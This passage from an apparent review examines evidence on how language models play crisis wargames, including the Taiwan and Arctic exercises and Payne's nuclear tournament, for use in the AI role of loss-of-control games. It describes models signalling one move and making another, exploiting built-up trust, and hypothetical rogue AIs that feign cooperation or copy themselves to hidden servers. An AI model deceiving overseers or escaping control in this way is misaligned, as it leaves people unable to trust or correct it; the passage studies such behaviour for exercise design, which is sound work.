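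Models that follow personas more closely may also exaggerate them. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented people, each described by 26 attributes, and had them fill in a standard personality questionnaire. In the models that followed the descriptions most closely, the gap between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait was more than six standard deviations, and 13.7 in the worst case. Psychologists call a gap of two "huge". So where the older models ignored "aggressive sociopath", a newer one might exaggerate it. Adding more personas did not fill the gaps between these extremes. The study included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so its findings may not hold for the systems that organisers would actually use.

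One of the eight, MiniMax-M2-Her, shows that a model's unusual answers can be mostly noise. Its answers were more complex than people's, and almost all of them lay outside the range of real human answers. On a measure of variety alone, it would have looked like the best model in the test. But it barely followed its descriptions, and when Xiao and colleagues had the same persona introduce itself three times, the versions differed almost as much as introductions by different personas. An organiser who gets a startling move from a model in the AI role could first run the same role card again to see whether the model pursues a similar plan.

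## Language models as a US security council and as Russia

In the AI role, a model would write its own moves, and live opponents would answer them. In the studies that compared models with experts and students, the models chose moves from menus, and nobody reacted to them as an opponent would. Two exercises at George Mason University's National Security Institute are closer to the AI role. In the first, GPT-4 played an American security council against a human China team. In the second, ChatGPT played Russia against officers from NATO countries.

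### Two councils in one crisis

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a wargame that the institute held in December 2023. The game was adapted from a scenario by Jacquelyn Schneider and resembles the one in the expert study. In the scenario, an American destroyer breaks down near the Taiwan Strait in 2026, Chinese coast guard vessels surround it, and gunfire turns back a helicopter that comes to help.

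Two councils of deputy cabinet officials managed the crisis separately and at the same time. One consisted of nine people, most of them former officials, officers or Senate staff. The other was GPT-4, which had the same background documents as the people and no special training. It played all nine deputies, knowing only their job titles, and then made a recommendation for the whole council. The institute's staff played China and answered each council separately. In each of three forty-minute turns, both councils had to rank seven goals, such as protecting American service members or deterring China, and recommend actions. The organisers assumed that the president adopted whatever a council recommended.

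| Turn | China's pressure | Human council | GPT-4 council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ships surround the disabled destroyer | Reach the destroyer, with lethal force if nothing less works | Use force only if China directly threatens American forces, and seek high-level talks |
| 2 | Blocked trade routes, cyberattacks on Taiwan, jamming | Refuse to leave, prepare to escort merchant ships, secretly attack the jamming systems | Strengthen Taiwan's cyber defences, sanction some Chinese commanders, prepare humanitarian aid |
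| 3 | Electronics embargo, loss of an American satellite, troops near two small Taiwanese islands | Heavy sanctions, including on Xi Jinping, ship escorts, a warning that attacks on satellites are acts of war | Prepare a rapid military response near the islands, condemn China internationally, track satellite debris |

The human players kept escalating, while GPT-4 mostly reacted to whatever China had just done and never told China what would happen if it carried on. The China team backed down against the human players, but against GPT-4 it seized the islands of Kinmen and Matsu and kept up its blockade in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

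The councils also ranked their goals differently. Once the destroyer could sail again, the human players ranked the safety of American personnel much lower, and access to the strait and a peaceful end to the crisis higher. GPT-4 kept the safety of personnel first throughout. This could suggest that it fixes on its first goal, but the evidence is limited. GPT-4 ranked goals for only four of the nine deputies in the first turn and for none at the start of the second, and the organisers forgot to ask in the third. They had also decided not to repeat questions that GPT-4 left unanswered, to keep the game realistic.

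The ending is even weaker evidence about GPT-4's strategy, because it depended on what the China team believed. Jaffer, the institute's founder and director, chaired the human council, and his own staff played China. The China team was not fully separate from the human council's meetings, and its members presumably knew which council was GPT-4, so they had several reasons to take the human council's threats more seriously. The fate of the islands is odd on any reading, since the human council had decided not to defend them and GPT-4 had started preparing to. The after-action reviews suggest that GPT-4's change of course came too late to alter the China team's opinion of it. Jaffer and Jones add that Americans playing China may have reacted as Americans would.

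GPT-4 proposed things that the human players hadn't thought of, including evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. In the debriefs, the players said they would probably have adopted some of these if a member of staff or an AI assistant had raised them. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 considers different options from people, because nine people in one game are a small sample and any emergency planner would recognise the proposals. The players also made a move that GPT-4 never recommended. They remembered the "Tanker War" with Iran in the 1980s and decided to have the navy escort merchant ships through the strait.

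### Cautious in one game and aggressive in another

*Human vs. Machine* warned that models can be more aggressive than experts, while the institute's game suggests the opposite. But the models in *Human vs. Machine* also preferred to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 gave the carrier group almost exactly that order in the institute's game. Beyond the question of who shoots first, the results of the two studies mostly differ.

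Differences in the prompts and the human players could explain the disagreement. In the expert study, the models chose more aggressively when told to imitate a discussion among human officials than when they stated a team's choices directly. The institute gave GPT-4 a list of job titles and asked for recommendations. The expert study had 48 human teams, some of which may well have been as forceful as Jaffer's council, while the institute recruited nine people. If those nine had happened to be cautious, Jaffer and Jones might have reported that the model and the humans played alike.

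The goals assigned to players may matter more than any of this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. In the first two versions, the players set their own agendas and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause.

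In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a rival explanation for why models in *AI Arms and Influence* were ready to use nuclear weapons. They attribute it to the training text, since published nuclear strategy has much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because GPT-4 was presumably trained on many of the same strategists' work and still spent most of the Taiwan game trying to de-escalate.

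Whether a language model plays more boldly or more carefully than people seems to depend on the model, the prompt, the game and the people in the comparison. So an organiser who wants an AI player that is bolder or more careful than people can't rely on just any language model.

### A model as Russia

The second exercise, in November 2025, is closer to a loss-of-control game because the model played the opponent. Keelin Wolfe, who heads the institute's wargaming programme, describes it in George Mason University's report. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve countries played NATO, and an off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia. In the opening scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO has to work out whether the platform is a civilian project or a military advance.

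The role card was more elaborate than the one in the Taiwan game. It gave numerical weights to parts of the Russian state, with the Putin regime weighted most heavily. The weights shifted slightly with events, so the Ministry of Defence gained 0.1 if NATO used force, for example. The card also included a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. On each turn the model had to weigh all of this and produce a single national decision, with a short rationale and one line on each institution's view. A gamemaster checked the moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. The NATO players had thirty minutes to reach a majority position. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act.

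When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared that NATO would lose the public argument.

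Four outside experts on Russia reviewed the game afterwards. They and the attachés largely agreed that the model had played a coherent and often recognisable Russia. The model kept up the pressure while staying below open conflict, and it moved between military, economic, legal and media action as NATO responded.

They also found it too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, never reacted out of proportion and never used the personal contacts between heads of state that are typical of Russian crises. Its plans always worked as a coordinated whole, whereas real Russian operations suffer from supply problems, corruption and subordinates who distort their reports. Some participants thought it would have raised the pressure whatever NATO did. Its larger purpose was sometimes unclear. At one point it proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed to serve no particular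 Russian aim.

### Is a calm Russia a non-human one?

The exercise can't directly show whether the model's strategy was non-human, because no human team played Russia under the same rules. The reviewers compared the model with the real Russia. A human player with the same scoring scheme might also have avoided nuclear threats, since the scheme penalised them.

Wolfe attributes much of the missing volatility to the prompt, which gave no weight to emotion or to bluffs that rely on the other side backing down first. It described Russia as a set of institutions and left out Putin's temperament and appetite for risk. Wolfe also suspects that language models tend towards reasoned, consensus-style answers because they learn from such a broad mix of text. Under this averaging explanation, the model's Russia would resemble a sensible committee of people.

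The friction was probably missing because the institute had assumed that the model would supply breakdowns from general knowledge. Human players also write orders as if the orders will work, and the umpire is usually the one who makes a convoy break down.

On this evidence, the model's calm reflected the absence of some human behaviour rather than an unfamiliar strategy.

A language model that leaves out human behaviour could still be useful in the AI role. A fictional AI needn't care about humiliation or have a nervous general who hides bad news from it. Human role-players may give it these weaknesses without noticing, as they may have done when their AIs refused to build successors. A model that sticks to its aims and coordinates its moves well might give the other players a better opponent, or at least a less human one.

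The steady, step-by-step pressure would be a weakness in the AI role. People who prepare for rogue AI worry about a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, and a player that pushes a little harder each turn will never show them that behavior. League and Dawson saw a cruder version of the same rigidity in Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened in the game. They call this reciting instead of reasoning. In a loss-of-control game, the equivalent would be an AI that copies itself to a hidden server on schedule because that is what happens in stories about rogue AI.

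The lack of purpose would probably hurt more, since an AI must have plans in order to hide them. Wolfe suggests fixing an objective at the start, letting the gamemaster see it, and making the model record which alternatives it rejected and why. Organisers of AI games could easily do this, and those who roll dice for the AI's values already fix an objective at the start. But an explicit objective also changed how League and Dawson's players behaved, so a model given one may no longer be calm.

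The organisers should restore friction for the AI too. An escaped system would lose servers, run copies with outdated instructions and depend on people who let it down. If the organisers leave out these setbacks, the players will face an unrealistically strong AI and may conclude that resistance was hopeless.

### People misread machines

Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025) raises an objection that would apply even if the model played well. Stephen Worman, who directs RAND's Center for Gaming, and his colleague Bryan Rooney argue that people are good at interpreting other people but often bad at interpreting machines. Problems between two parties tend to start when one misunderstands the other. If a machine replaces one of the parties, the organisers may learn more about how people deal with machines than about the crisis they meant to study.

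Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins £3. Players who expect the others to reason the problem all the way through should pick zero. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, largely because more of them picked zero against the models. Those who did said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate, but both models had picked 50.

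The mistake didn't hurt the students' results. Any number below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50, so a student could misjudge the models completely and still win. The models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and newer ones would surely play this game better. But in crisis games too, a good outcome for the human side doesn't show that anybody understood the opponent.

In the Arctic exercise, the model declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the basis of the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. Wolfe lists the citation among the model's factual errors, but also lists an invented legal framework among its successes, because it forced the attachés to debate how to challenge a claim with no legal basis. These appear to be the same move, and players on the NATO side would not have been able to tell whether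 it was a deliberate Russian ploy or a model's mistake.

This is a serious defect in a game about Russia, but in a loss-of-control game, how people interpret a machine is part of the subject. Officials may one day have to decide whether a strange message from an AI is a threat, a bluff or an error, and practice against a real machine could help them. Worman and Rooney's objection is therefore much weaker here, and their point about interaction could even be a reason to use a model.

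That reason wouldn't depend on the model thinking in a non-human way, though. The students changed their play before they had seen any move by ChatGPT or Claude, so the label alone was enough to change it. An organiser could produce the same effect by telling the players that a hidden person is a language model. What players learn from today's chatbots also may not apply to other systems. If they learn that the AI's false claims are usually mistakes, they will be badly prepared for a system that deceives them deliberately.

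Another of Worman and Rooney's points is harder to answer. They accept AI in games about well-understood topics, where organisers can check the results by other methods, but they see the greatest danger where both the topic and the type of game are new. Loss of control is poorly understood, and organisers are still inventing the games. Russia experts could at least say what ChatGPT got wrong when it played Russia, but there are no equivalent experts on how a rogue superintelligence behaves.

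### Speed and volume

The easiest difference to defend between a model and a human role-player may be how much each can do. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines states that let AI models run their strategy against other states' models. He tried various scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had them react to one another's moves, and calls the results anecdotal. They suggested to him that AI agents would trade dozens of moves a day, always probing for an advantage, while human leaders struggled to keep up. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral towards conflict.

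Any one of those moves might be ordinary. Tempo differs from frequency, repertoire or goals because a person could think of every move and still be unable to make them all in time. It also eases the limit on a human role-player's attention. Some of the attachés in the Arctic exercise already felt constant pressure from the speed of ChatGPT's replies, although it made only one decision per turn.

Most crisis games would waste this advantage, because if the AI submits one set of orders per turn, it hardly matters whether it took ten seconds or twenty minutes to write them. To use the speed, organisers would have to let the model act many times between human turns and tell the players only about actions that someone in the fictional world would notice. They would also need a faster way to judge moves, because a human gamemaster couldn't rule on hundreds of them. The human players would then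 return from each discussion to find that the situation had changed, which is probably closer to what dealing with a fast AI would be like.

Human players could imitate part of this if the rules gave the AI three actions for every human one, or if several people shared the AI role. The model's advantage would be doing more of this work at lower cost.

Making more moves doesn't make the AI a better opponent either. In the Taiwan game, GPT-4 produced long lists that covered nearly everything a policymaker might consider, and the China team concluded that it had no will to fight. Mazarr's trials had models playing one another, so they can't show how much of a fast exchange human players would notice or understand. An organiser could find out by running the same game twice, once with the AI limited to one action per turn and once without a limit, and asking the players afterwards what they thought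 the AI was trying to do.

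## Three language models in a nuclear crisis tournament

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, presents the most widely reported evidence that language models handle a crisis differently from people. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with no human players. By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and neither side ever made a concession. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but much of this difference between the models and real states probably comes from the rules of the game rather than from non-human strategic thinking.

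### Rules and scoring

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which already have successors. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. Over 329 turns in total, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

The role cards describe two invented states. State Alpha has more and better nuclear weapons, and its young, Harvard-educated president worries about looking weak. State Beta has the bigger army, and its leader is a party veteran of humble origins, unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Payne based the states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and their leaders clearly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Every model played both states during the tournament.

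Each turn has three steps. The model first reflects on the situation, how far it can trust its opponent and how good its own judgement is. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces what it intends to do, which Payne calls the signal, and chooses its actual move, which can be different. Both sides choose at the same time, and then each sees what the other did. Each model can look back over its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and serious deceptions stay on the record for longer.

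The models choose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who divided the escalation from a political crisis to all-out nuclear war into 44 steps. Eight of Payne's options are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The last ten are nuclear, starting with an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" and ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option has a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models did not see.

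These numbers largely decide who wins. Each turn, the side with the higher number gains "territory" in proportion to the gap. Territory stands for any kind of advantage, and a five-point lead wins outright. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces, and nuclear fighting wears them down much faster.

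Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even just an announcement, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

### Three styles of play

The table leaves games between copies of the same model out of the win counts, but includes them in the last column.

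| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Actions close to the signal | Games with a move at or above a limited nuclear strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 64% |

Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk". At low stakes, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where the nuclear options begin, its actions exceeded its signals 70% of the time. Opponents had a record of its moves but did not adjust to this pattern. Claude threatened to attack cities in most of its games but never chose all-out nuclear war.

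Gemini was hard to predict at every level. It was the only model in the tournament that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side believes the other is about to strike first.

GPT-5.2 played very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it mostly announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could push it. It lost all four of these games against other models. When it played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. With a deadline, it climbed the escalation ladder at least as far as a limited nuclear strike in every game and won six of eight. Against Claude, its record went from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one.

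The sample is small, but luck probably doesn't explain the pattern. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have come in deadline games only about 3% of the time. Its moves also averaged 200 on the ladder with a deadline and 78 without one.

It is harder to attribute the change to the deadline itself because, as Payne acknowledges, the deadline games used different scenarios. Some of those scenarios strongly encourage a nuclear attack. In the first-strike scenario, the players read that hesitation means annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In a regime-survival scenario, they read that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason but that "all options must be considered". In a third, State Alpha reads that it has weaker conventional forces and must rely on nuclear deterrence.

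A deadline also changes what a sensible player should do, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in a game about mineral deposits, where the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win everything. It was behind on turn 15, noted that there was no later turn to recover, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. People playing board games also become reckless on the last turn.

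Payne's most dramatic example of the reversal is weaker than it looks. In the regime-survival game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then hit Gemini with an all-out nuclear attack on turn 19. Payne reads this as GPT-5.2 exploiting that reputation. But on that turn GPT-5.2 had signalled a campaign of several tactical strikes and chose exactly that campaign, describing it as limited to military targets. The accident rule turned it into an all-out attack, though some of the paper's footnotes list all-out war as the model's choice. The campaign would have surprised Gemini anyway, since GPT-5.2 had threatened nuclear action the turn before and then used only conventional forces. Still, there is little sign that its earlier restraint was a trick.

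Unlike the model that played Russia in the Arctic exercise, GPT-5.2 showed its opponents a sudden switch from restraint to attack, and both Claude and Gemini misread it. But GPT-5.2 seems to have switched because the scenario changed, and a fictional AI that attacks people whenever a turn counter runs out would teach players to watch the counter.

### Signs of non-human thinking

Payne finds three things in the results that look foreign to human strategy. The first is how casually the models treated nuclear weapons. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a shorter account of the study, he writes that the models showed little horror at nuclear war, although he had reminded them of its effects. They drew a line between battlefield use and the destruction of cities, but not at first use, where the taboo has held since 1945. He told Axios that the "agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold"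 (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

He suggests two explanations. Fear may have helped Kennedy and Khrushchev avoid war in 1962, and models have none. Or the taboo may be weaker than it looks, because the record contains only crises that ended without nuclear use and we have never seen the taboo under enough pressure. If the second explanation is right, the models are more like people than history suggests.

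Another sign is that, in roughly 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight conciliatory options. They sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest option they chose was a return to starting positions, which they picked 45 times. Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suspects either that training teaches models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

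Payne's last and most interesting claim is that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for avoiding escalation, strong enough that it kept losing games it had analysed correctly. Under a deadline GPT-5.2 did escalate, but it still limited its strikes to military targets and stopped short of all-out war. Payne concludes that language models bring trained preferences into strategy, and that these shape behaviour in ways that neither theories of rational choice nor known human biases capture. He says he cannot prove RLHF is the cause, since he has no access to OpenAI's training.

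Only the last of these would be a difference in goals. The other two are at most differences in frequency, because the models chose every move from a menu that a person wrote. A difference in repertoire could appear only in the models' announcements and private reasoning.

### What the game rewarded

The 95% figure counts games in which either side went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike, so it does not show that the models usually chose nuclear weapons. A critical post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model made moves at that level at most 11% of the time.

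The count also includes some moves that were not attacks. Payne's threshold covers a threat to destroy major cities and a final warning, which are both above the limited strike on the ladder. He reports three cases in which a side threatened strategic nuclear attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Accidents raised the count further. They happened 46 times in 18 of the 21 games and always made a move more aggressive. A nuclear threat is one step below a limited strike, so the smallest accident was enough to turn a threat into an attack. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from accidents, as both the post and Payne note. Payne also writes that GPT "proved willing" to go that far, but accidents are not evidence of willingness.

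Removing these cases would probably lower the figure without changing the overall impression. The scoring is a bigger problem. Since the higher move gains territory, a concession always loses territory unless the opponent concedes even more. The victory conditions don't count deaths. Until somebody has used a tactical nuclear weapon, a threat against cities earns no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat. Payne meant this rule to preserve the importance of the nuclear threshold, but it gives a player who wants effective threats a reason to cross it.

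The models did not see the numbers, but they did see the territory balance and the scenarios. All seven scenarios describe defeat, hesitation or backing down as a disaster. In the alliance scenario, for example, looking weak will make partners defect to the rival. No scenario mentions anything both sides could gain from a compromise. A player who takes these instructions seriously has no reason to concede, so Payne's two explanations for the missing concessions may not be needed.

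The same problem affects one of his tests of strategic theory. Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a rising state challenges a declining one, partly because the challenger fears that its chance will pass. In every such game, the players reasoned that the opportunity might not come again, which Payne counts as support for the theory. But in two of the passages he quotes, Claude attributes that phrase to the scenario and its instructions, so it was repeating what it had been told.

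Payne argues that if the Cold War setting had determined the results, the three models would have played alike, and they did not. This is a reasonable argument about the differences between Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, which must come from the models or from chance. But it does not apply to the lack of concessions, which all three models shared. Plausible explanations for that are a feature of the game they all faced and whatever their training has in common.

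### Human ideas in the reasoning

Payne's study also contains much of the best evidence against the claim that the models' strategic thinking is non-human. He compares their reasoning with that of three human theorists, Kahn, Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. Schelling analysed how threats and commitments work, including how a leader can gain by seeming irrational. Jervis studied how leaders misread each other and drift into wars that neither wants. Payne found commitment reasoning of Schelling's kind in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. The models also wrote about ladders and rungs, as Kahn did, and in one game Claude described a "classic security dilemma spiral" and backed off from it.

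The models also made familiar human mistakes. GPT-5.2 kept expecting its opponents to be as restrained as it was, which Payne compares to the wishful thinking of governments before the First World War. When one side had an accident, the other took it for deliberate aggression, much as people tend to blame an opponent's character for what circumstances caused. The side that had the accident never explained that it was unintended, although the prompt invited it to consider doing so.

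This evidence deserves little more weight than the nuclear counts, because models that wrote about credibility and rungs were partly responding to their prompts. The form each model filled in asked whether the opponent's signals matched its actions and whether it carried out its threats, and the prompts mentioned "escalation control" and an "action rung".

The "madman" pose has a similar origin. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne sees an echo of Richard Nixon, who wanted his enemies to believe that he was unstable enough to use nuclear weapons. But Gemini was playing a leader whose role card called him unpredictable, and Claude said much the same when it played that leader. The card doesn't explain everything, since the models responded to it differently. Gemini discussed unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in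 14% and GPT-5.2 never.

Payne makes one direct argument that a model worked out something new. In 10 of 14 games, Claude threatened cities but escalated no further, and he writes that the distinction between threatening cities and destroying them appears nowhere in its training data as an explicit rule. He has not seen the training data. It very likely included the idea, because threatening cities to avoid having to destroy them is the basis of nuclear deterrence.

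GPT-5.2's trained preference does not look very foreign either. If RLHF caused it, it came from people who rewarded cautious answers. Payne compares the model to the liberal optimists whom the historian E. H. Carr criticised in 1939 for assuming that others would return their good faith. Psychologists have long found that people take bigger risks when they face a certain loss, which resembles what happened under the deadlines. The combination might be unusual, because a human leader who saw as clearly as GPT-5.2 that restraint was losing the war would probably have changed course sooner or been replaced. That is a guess, since the tournament had no human players for comparison.

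### How people might have played

Nobody seems to have published how often human players use nuclear weapons in this game or in another with the same scoring. The models can therefore be compared only with leaders in historical crises, who knew that real people would die. Students or officers playing for territory in a game that ends on turn 15 might also use nuclear weapons quite often.

Leo Keay, a researcher who built on Payne's work, comes closest to a human comparison. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, he argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran his own simulations hundreds of times, using concrete cases such as an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030. The model tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the war in a region but its state was not yet in danger.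 The strikes were usually limited. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining, whereas all of Payne's games between different models had a winner.

Keay says that tabletop exercises with people led him to the same conclusion about when nuclear use is most plausible. He gives no rates. The agreement may not be independent, because he supplied the model with doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames, and it may have repeated what he had learned from earlier human players. Even so, his results suggest that a model given a more realistic scenario can escalate in ways that people find recognisable.

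Other model games also suggest that the 95% figure depends on the set-up. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, tested five older models in a different wargame. All five escalated in some form, but they used nuclear weapons only in some cases. In the Arctic exercise, where the scoring penalised escalation, ChatGPT played Russia and made no nuclear threats.

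Payne's figures for how opponents reacted to nuclear moves are also inconsistent. The paper gives 25% as the rate at which opponents de-escalated after any of 268 nuclear-level moves, including mere announcements. For moves at or above a limited strike, it gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. Payne's shorter account and the Axios report give 25% as the rate after actual nuclear use. By any of these figures, nuclear moves usually failed to make the other side back down, as one would expect when backing down loses points.

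### Data about models

Panda and Reddie accept that Payne's design is thoughtful but think calling such tournaments wargames is a category error. In their view, a wargame exists to draw out human judgement under pressure. It is valuable because it shows how players reason, which information they discount, how a team restrains or provokes its members, and what players say afterwards. A game between models provides data about models. Since people will probably still be in charge in a real nuclear crisis, such data is little help in predicting how one would go.

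Their explanation for the escalation, that published nuclear strategy contains little about backing down, also applies to official statements. To deter attacks, governments have to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and the records of those meetings rarely become training text.

If this is right, the models were playing like the published literature on nuclear war rather than like the people who have had to decide about it. That would be an odd sort of non-human thinking, since it would come entirely from human sources but could still differ a good deal from any official's play. A loss-of-control game has a similar problem. A quiet shutdown makes a poor story, so fiction and forecasts about rogue AI probably contain more takeovers than AIs that accept an order to shut down.

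GPT-5.2's restraint when it faced no deadline counts against this explanation, as did GPT-4's caution in the Taiwan game. Panda and Reddie also describe Payne as suggesting that RLHF makes models eager to escalate, but his hypothesis is closer to the reverse, that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate.

Their main objection, like Worman and Rooney's to machine players, is much weaker when the role is an AI. In a loss-of-control exercise, the human players still supply the judgement that Panda and Reddie want to study. The organisers need somebody to play a machine, so behaviour that comes from a machine is no longer out of place. If current models conceal accidents, or go further than they said they would once the stakes rise, officials who may have to deal with such systems should see it.

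But Payne's tournament provides less of that data than it seems to. His models were playing Cold War leaders, so the results show how they portray such leaders when escalation is advantageous. A model playing an AI would have a different role card, different powers and probably no territory to win. Organisers might therefore not see the same recklessness in the AI role.

### Choosing a model for the role

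The tournament's firmest result is that the models differed from each other. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, concludes from the study that future competition could depend as much on which model a side picks as on anything else. Language models are therefore not a single kind of player in a crisis game. If Claude had played the AI, the other players would have met an opponent that kept its word until the stakes rose, while with Gemini they would have learned not to trust anything it announced.

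Payne had seen differences of this kind in an earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), which ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets five and the other gets none. A match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. The opponents included ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase.

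The models made nearly 32,000 decisions, and each company's had a recognisable style. Google's models exploited players who cooperated and punished those who betrayed them. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when the results were disastrous for them. Anthropic's model was the most forgiving and would resume cooperating after being exploited. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models could not simply have repeated a known answer, because the uncertain length of a match and the presence of other models made the best strategy hard to know in advance.

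Payne sees striking parallels between the models' styles in the nuclear tournament and in the earlier prisoner's dilemma study, although the models were a generation apart. The parallel is good for Gemini, fair for GPT-5.2 without a deadline, and poor for Claude, which was the most forgiving player in the earlier study but in the nuclear games built trust at low stakes and then exploited it. The earlier Claude was also a different product, the small Claude 3 Haiku, and the two studies' games rewarded different things. Each combination of settings in the main prisoner's dilemma experiment ran only once, and the nuclear tournament gave each model only 12 games against rivals across seven scenarios, so the styles may be partly luck.

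An organiser should therefore not choose a model for the AI role by its published personality. It would be safer to run the actual role card several times with each candidate, telling the model in some runs but not others when the game will end. If the tests had included only games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 would have seemed the most cautious of the three.

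## Similar answers within and across language models

Running a role card several times, or with several models, is useful only if the results differ. Studies of short written answers suggest that the results may differ less than an organiser would hope. The best known is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Yulia Tsvetkov, one of the researchers, says in a news item from the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) that the similarity could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors".

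### How similar the answers were

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 questions from real chatbot conversations that each have many possible good answers. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 of the questions 50 times apiece, at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is close to 1 for nearly identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

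Some answers matched word for word. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, which is not very surprising since one company makes both. But DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also shared whole phrases in their advertisements for the same phone case.

None of these tasks involved strategy. The original questions were at most 200 characters long, more than half asked for creative writing, and no opponent responded to the models' answers. The results are a reason to check for repetition in a crisis game, but they can't show how much there would be.

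The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues report that 1,250 answers from 25 models formed just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. Of 2,150 answers that the original team shared with them, from a different set of 43 models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% used the river, and the rest used many rarer images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle.

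The models concentrated heavily on one idea but still gave others. Their answers also varied less on time than on most of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

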